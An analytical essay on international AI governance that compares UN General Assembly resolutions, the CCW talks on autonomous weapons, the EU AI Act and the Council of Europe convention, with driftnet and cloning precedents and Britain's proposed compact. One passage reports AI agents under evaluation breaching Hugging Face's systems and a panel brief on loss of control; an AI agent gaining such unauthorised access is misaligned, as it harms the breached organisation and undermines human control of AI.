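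The General Assembly probably has the votes to convene a treaty conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. If all of them voted to convene a conference, opponents would need more than 65 votes to deny them a two-thirds majority. But a government can want a treaty and still want it negotiated in the CCW in Geneva. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned in the same speech against moving the talks out of the CCW. South Korea and India made similar points about splitting the work between forums. The 163 votes in October were for talks inside the CCW, and not all of those states would vote for a conference outside it.

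The case for negotiating in Geneva is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, and a rule they accepted would change more on the battlefield than one they ignored. States may also become less committed to a treaty that these powers have not joined. Canada took the campaign against landmines out of the CCW in 1996, and a treaty banning them opened for signature the next year, but Russia never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they did not want to be without mines when Russia had them. Governments could quite quickly come to feel the same about drones.

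This argument assumes that the military powers will agree to something worthwhile if other states wait, and little in the 2026 talks suggests they will. They would easily agree to a protocol that only restated existing law, but it would add hardly anything to what binds them now. A treaty among willing states would at least bind those states, and because many of them buy weapons from others, it might also shrink the market for the worst designs.

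Opponents of talks in New York sometimes take part anyway. The United States and the European Union opposed the cybercrime committee in 2019, and the Assembly created it by only 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. They then took part for years, because the committee was going to write a treaty with or without them, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote. By contrast, nearly all US allies stayed away from the nuclear ban talks. Attendance at talks on autonomous weapons would probably fall somewhere in between. Belgium, a NATO member, co-sponsored the seven-state proposal, so at least some European NATO members would take part even if the United States did not.

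Article 8 of the CCW offers a middle way, which Panama raised at the September meeting. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, well below the 98 states it counted in November, though some of those might object to a procedure meant to avoid the consensus rule. However, under Article 8 the conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia would certainly argue that it could still block the final text.

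The closest guide to the next two years is the history of cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives. When the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. Within months, the threat of a separate process led the United States to support talks in the CCW, which it had resisted. The Oslo group finished its treaty banning the weapons in 2008, but the largest military powers never joined it. The CCW kept negotiating a weaker protocol until 2011, when about fifty states, many of them already bound by the stricter treaty, refused to accept it.

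## What non-binding status means for governing AI

The Assembly has called for negotiations on autonomous weapons but not on civilian AI, so its recommendations on civilian AI will probably remain non-binding for years. People disagree about how much that matters in practice. Governments have sometimes followed an Assembly recommendation about as faithfully as a treaty, but usually because national laws or the threat of lost trade backed it. The Assembly's texts on civilian AI have very little such backing so far.

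### Four texts on civilian AI

The United States introduced resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to a United Nations press summary. The resolution encourages states to promote the testing of AI systems before release, ways for outsiders to report faults and misuse, and the labelling of AI-generated content. States are to do this "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, so each government decides whether to act.

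The Assembly makes its firmest request in paragraph 5, which calls upon states and, "where applicable", others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The request adds no duty for systems that cannot comply, because a government that uses software to pick people for detention by ethnicity, for example, is already breaking the law. The request about undue risks goes further because it can cover lawful systems. For example, a court might find a welfare office's fraud detector lawful if staff check every case, even if it wrongly flags a few innocent claimants each month. The Assembly could still consider the risk undue, but the government would be free to disagree.

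The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), resolution 78/311, is about helping poorer countries build and use AI. China introduced it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports. The resolution encourages states that can afford it to train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so nobody has to hand over technology they want to keep.

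In September 2024 world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The Compact uses the first person plural ("We recognize"), so it reads like a joint promise by governments, but it is an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1 and has no more legal force than the resolution. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's aims for AI, which include building capacity in developing countries and promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The leaders also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

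The Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, again without a vote. That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), uses unusually firm verbs in its twelve operative paragraphs. The Assembly "establishes" the panel and the dialogue, "decides" to convene the dialogue every year, and "requires" candidates for the panel to disclose their conflicts of interest. It can use such firm language because both are UN bodies.

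The Assembly makes a request of states only in paragraph 11, where it "encourages" them, along with companies and foundations, to support the panel and the dialogue with voluntary contributions. Even the staff support must come from the UN's existing resources. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

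The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not stop the panel from starting work, but the resolution does not oblige the US government to help it.

All of these resolutions except the one adopting the Global Digital Compact expressly exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles in separate resolutions from its First Committee. The division depends on how AI is used, so the same system can fall on either side. Resolution 78/265 covers a language model that summarises patient records for a hospital, but not the same model when an army uses it to summarise intelligence.

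### What the panel and the dialogue did in 2026

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel noted that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that waiting for firm evidence could cost them the chance to act in time.

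In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief published that September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concludes that halting this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control.

That was quick for a UN body that had had members for only seven months. But the Assembly gave the panel the job of synthesising existing research, with no power to inspect companies or demand their records. If a developer kept a similar incident secret, the panel could not compel the company to disclose it.

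The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries.

The three scholars read the participants' statements and found little common ground. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights. Access to the technology seemed to them the theme most likely to produce commitments.

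The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were more upbeat and listed four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments broadly agree that AI has great promise as well as risks, that gaps in computing power and skills hold many countries back, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments, if any, would dispute these points or have to change their conduct because of them.

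The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be harder. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, its co-chairs will hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that begins that September, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, acknowledged the UN's limits. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when she was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules, she began her answer by saying that it "is always the sum of 193 member states".

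### Companies and the two binding texts

Most advanced AI comes from companies, and the Assembly cannot place duties on them. It "invites" or "encourages" the private sector in its resolutions, but a developer breaks no law by ignoring the invitation.

A state can give a resolution's terms legal force by enacting them in domestic law. If a parliament copies the Assembly's words about testing before release into a statute and attaches a fine, developers in that country have a legal duty to test, which comes entirely from the statute. The same developers might have no such duty in a neighboring country, even if it joined the same consensus at the Assembly.

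The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies directly to companies, including foreign ones that offer their systems in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

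The other text is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Non-members can also join, and the 21 signatories by June 2026 included several states outside Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to companies or to address the risks companies create by other means.

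Even a treaty described as binding obliges no government until it enters into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, three of them by Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers the period to at least mid-June 2026 and still gives no date of entry into force for the EU. Nearly two years after the first signatures, the treaty apparently still bound no government, just as resolution 78/265 binds none.

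The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence, which the Council's founding statute places outside its remit. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The EU AI Act likewise does not cover systems that a state or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a supplier sells the same system to an army and to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers the police use.

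The EU's legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they considered public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is a respectable legal position, but it leaves the subject to the CCW and the Assembly. The main binding AI law therefore does not cover the autonomous weapons that the Assembly's recommendations address.

### Driftnets and cloning

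Two older resolutions give some idea of when a recommendation works. In the 1980s fishing fleets, mostly from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, used drifting nets up to about 50 kilometres long on the high seas. The nets caught squid and tuna but also drowned large numbers of dolphins and seabirds. The Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote on 20 December 1991, calling on states to halve this fishing by mid-1992 and stop it entirely by the end of that year.

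The large fleets mostly did stop, and several things besides the resolution help explain why. South Pacific countries had already negotiated a treaty against long driftnets in 1989. Japan, which had the most to lose, told the United States in November 1991, before the Assembly adopted the resolution, that it would end its driftnet fishing. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law under which ships that used the nets could lose access to American ports and their countries could lose the right to sell fish to the United States. Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN, ended its driftnet fishing too.

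Binding rules followed. European law banned driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres from 1992 and, for tuna and some other species, driftnets of any length from 2002. Some French and Italian boats kept using them, and in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that both governments had failed to enforce the ban. Fisheries organisations for the Mediterranean, the western Pacific and the Indian Ocean adopted bans that normally bind their members. Grant Hewison, a lawyer, argued in 1994 that the moratorium itself had become legally binding. He may be right, but a fishing company worried about its American customers had reason to comply either way.

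The cloning declaration went very differently. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby, which hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. Neither side could get its treaty, so on 8 March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration, resolution 59/280, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

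In its 2005 Declaration on Human Cloning, the Assembly called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of embryo research could read this as a complete ban, while supporters could say their research was compatible with human dignity. Britain, which licensed such research, voted against the declaration and said it would not change the British approach. South Korea took a similar position. Two months later, scientists in Newcastle working under a British licence announced that they had cloned a human embryo.

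The table sets both cases beside resolution 78/265.

| | Driftnets, 46/215 | Human cloning, 59/280 | Civilian AI, 78/265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Adopted without a vote | 84–34–37 | Adopted without a vote |
| What the Assembly asked for | End large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 31 December 1992 | Prohibit cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | Promote safe AI, and stop uses that cannot comply with human rights law |
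| States whose conduct mattered most | Japan had already agreed to stop | Britain and South Korea refused | The United States introduced it and China did not block it |
| Pressure behind the request | American trade law, then European law and fisheries bodies | None from outside | The EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted for its own reasons |

Resolution 78/265 was adopted by consensus, like the driftnet resolution, but its wording is as vague as the cloning declaration's. Compliance with the driftnet resolution could be checked, because an inspector can measure a net and the Assembly had set a deadline. Nobody can measure whether a government has "promoted" trustworthy AI. Governments can easily agree to wording that loose, and it is hard to violate.

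Driftnet fishing was also easier to govern than AI, for reasons that the wording of a resolution cannot change. A fishing boat with a 50-kilometre net is visible from an aircraft, and the fleets had other ways to catch squid. A developer that skips a safety test leaves much less for outsiders to see, and it may gain a few weeks on its competitors.

### Do governments keep binding promises better?

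A good record of compliance with treaties may be weak evidence that binding law changes what states do, because governments choose which promises to make binding and may choose only the easy ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996. They suggested that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

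Research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to tell whether a commitment changes what governments do. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that members that accepted it imposed fewer restrictions than those that did not. In 2005, Jana von Stein accounted for the fact that governments accept the article when they already expect to comply, and found that much of the apparent effect came from which governments accepted it rather than from the commitment itself.

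In the broadest review, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 strongest. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties outside those fields work better. The review compared having a treaty with not having one, so it can't show that a recommendation would have done as well. It does suggest that making a text binding achieves less on its own than campaigners hope.

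Direct comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements tend to be sets of case studies. In 1998 David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff edited a collection of fourteen case studies on environmental agreements. In those cases, governments usually complied with binding commitments, partly because the commitments were cautious. Non-binding commitments were often more ambitious, and governments that missed them had sometimes changed more than governments that met modest binding ones.

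In 1987, for example, the countries around the North Sea declared that they would halve the nutrients they discharged into sensitive areas by 1995. Several met the phosphorus target, but the group largely missed the nitrogen target, since much of the nitrogen runs off farmland. A treaty might well have set a lower target.

In 2006, Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad studied cases on sea pollution, air pollution and fisheries. They found that states agreed on ambitious aims more easily in soft law, but that hard law was better at getting those aims carried out. They attributed part of this advantage to intrusive checks on what states were doing, and noted that non-binding agreements could include such checks too. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because governments could agree to inspections or incident reports without a treaty.

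There is some evidence about voluntary promises on AI, though it concerns companies, not states. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their eight commitments to the White House, using what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was just over half of the available marks. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained system), the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores may be too harsh, because a company could guard its weights well without publishing the details. But outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, and no authority can make a company show that it has kept a voluntary promise.

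In 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant catalogued 634 soft law programmes on AI, including codes, principles and standards. Fewer than a third mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them.

### For and against soft law

"Soft law" is lawyers' term for written standards that states agree on without accepting a legal obligation. In the classic case for it, published in 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that soft law is easier to negotiate, restricts states' freedom of action less, and suits subjects where nobody yet knows how a rule will turn out. It can also be a step towards binding law.

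AI fits that description well. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 ten days after its sponsors circulated the formal draft on 11 March 2024, although they had been negotiating it for some months. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Every UN member could take part in the Assembly's consensus, while the Council of Europe's convention had 21 signatories. The Assembly can also rewrite the panel's terms in a single resolution, whereas states that want to change a treaty usually have to negotiate and ratify the amendment.

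Not every treaty is slow to change, though. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten its limits on chemicals it already controls, and the new limits bind even those that voted no. Soft law's advantage in speed therefore depends a good deal on how negotiators design the treaty.

Jan Klabbers, a Dutch international lawyer and persistent critic of soft law, argued in the 1990s that it is either redundant, because courts end up treating a text as law or as not law, or harmful, because governments can use it to exercise power without the formalities that make them accountable. For example, a person harmed by a badly tested AI system could not win damages in court on the ground that a government ignored resolution 78/265.

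A state can also easily withdraw its support for a resolution. To leave a treaty, a state normally has to give notice and remains bound until the notice period ends. The United States introduced the first AI resolution in March 2024 and voted against the scientific panel's members less than two years later, with no procedure to follow. A treaty would not have prevented a change of policy, as the recent departures from the landmine treaty show, but it would have made the change slower and more public.

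Critics worry most that non-binding measures will only look like action. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, list "hollowness" as one of two risks for global AI governance and apply it to the UN's new mechanisms. Critics make the same complaint about the yearly AI summits. In February 2026, 86 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration in Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and critics called it too generic to protect the public.

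The complaint is fair about the Delhi declaration but only partly fair about the Assembly. The panel now exists and has published inconvenient findings about a powerful company, which a declaration cannot do. But the Assembly has asked states for almost nothing specific on civilian AI, so even full compliance would change little. A treaty with the same wording would have the same weakness.

### Britain's plan for human control of AI

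On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

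Burnham did not specify whether the compact would be legally binding or whether "AI systems" would include military ones. The G20 has no power to make law, and its leaders normally issue declarations, so a political text is much more likely than a binding one. If the compact covers military systems, it will face the dispute over human control that has occupied the CCW for years, and if not, it will be another text that excludes defence.

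The plan is better placed to win support than the cloning declaration was. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and together they are home to most of the companies that build the most capable models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Even a non-binding compact that both accepted would matter more than a treaty among states with no frontier developers, much as Japan's agreement on driftnets mattered more than any landlocked country's vote.

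Some of the guardrails would be much easier to check than others. "AI does what we want" is about as vague as "the role of humans" in the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Incident reporting comes closest to a rule that an inspector could check. Governments could agree that developers must report any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to a named authority within 72 hours, which would make clear what counted as a breach. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. How specific those details are will be a good early sign of how serious the plan is.

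The weakest part of Britain's plan is probably its order. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham has a reason for this, since a law in one medium-sized country could not control developers in California or Hangzhou, and companies might launch their products elsewhere. But in the driftnet case governments did not wait. The South Pacific treaty came before the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, and the American trade law came into force before the Assembly's deadline passed. If the compact turns out to be non-binding, British developers will have no new duties until Parliament acts, so drafting the bill during the talks would make sense.

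The EU is better placed to apply the kind of pressure that the United States applied through its fish market in 1992, because few AI companies want to give up European customers. If the compact's reporting rule matched the AI Act's, a company from any G20 country that sold its models in Europe would already have a legal reason to comply.

Another Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), answers the problem of timing differently. It argues that a crisis could make governments willing to accept rules that they now refuse. It recommends that they prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with agreed red lines on unacceptable risks, so that they can adopt them quickly when the crisis comes. Under this plan, a non-binding text is useful mainly as a draft, as the 1963 declaration on outer space was for the treaty that followed. Drafting in advance takes few resources,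 and diplomats write better without the pressure of a crisis. However, a red line vague enough for every government to accept today may be too vague to be useful in a crisis.
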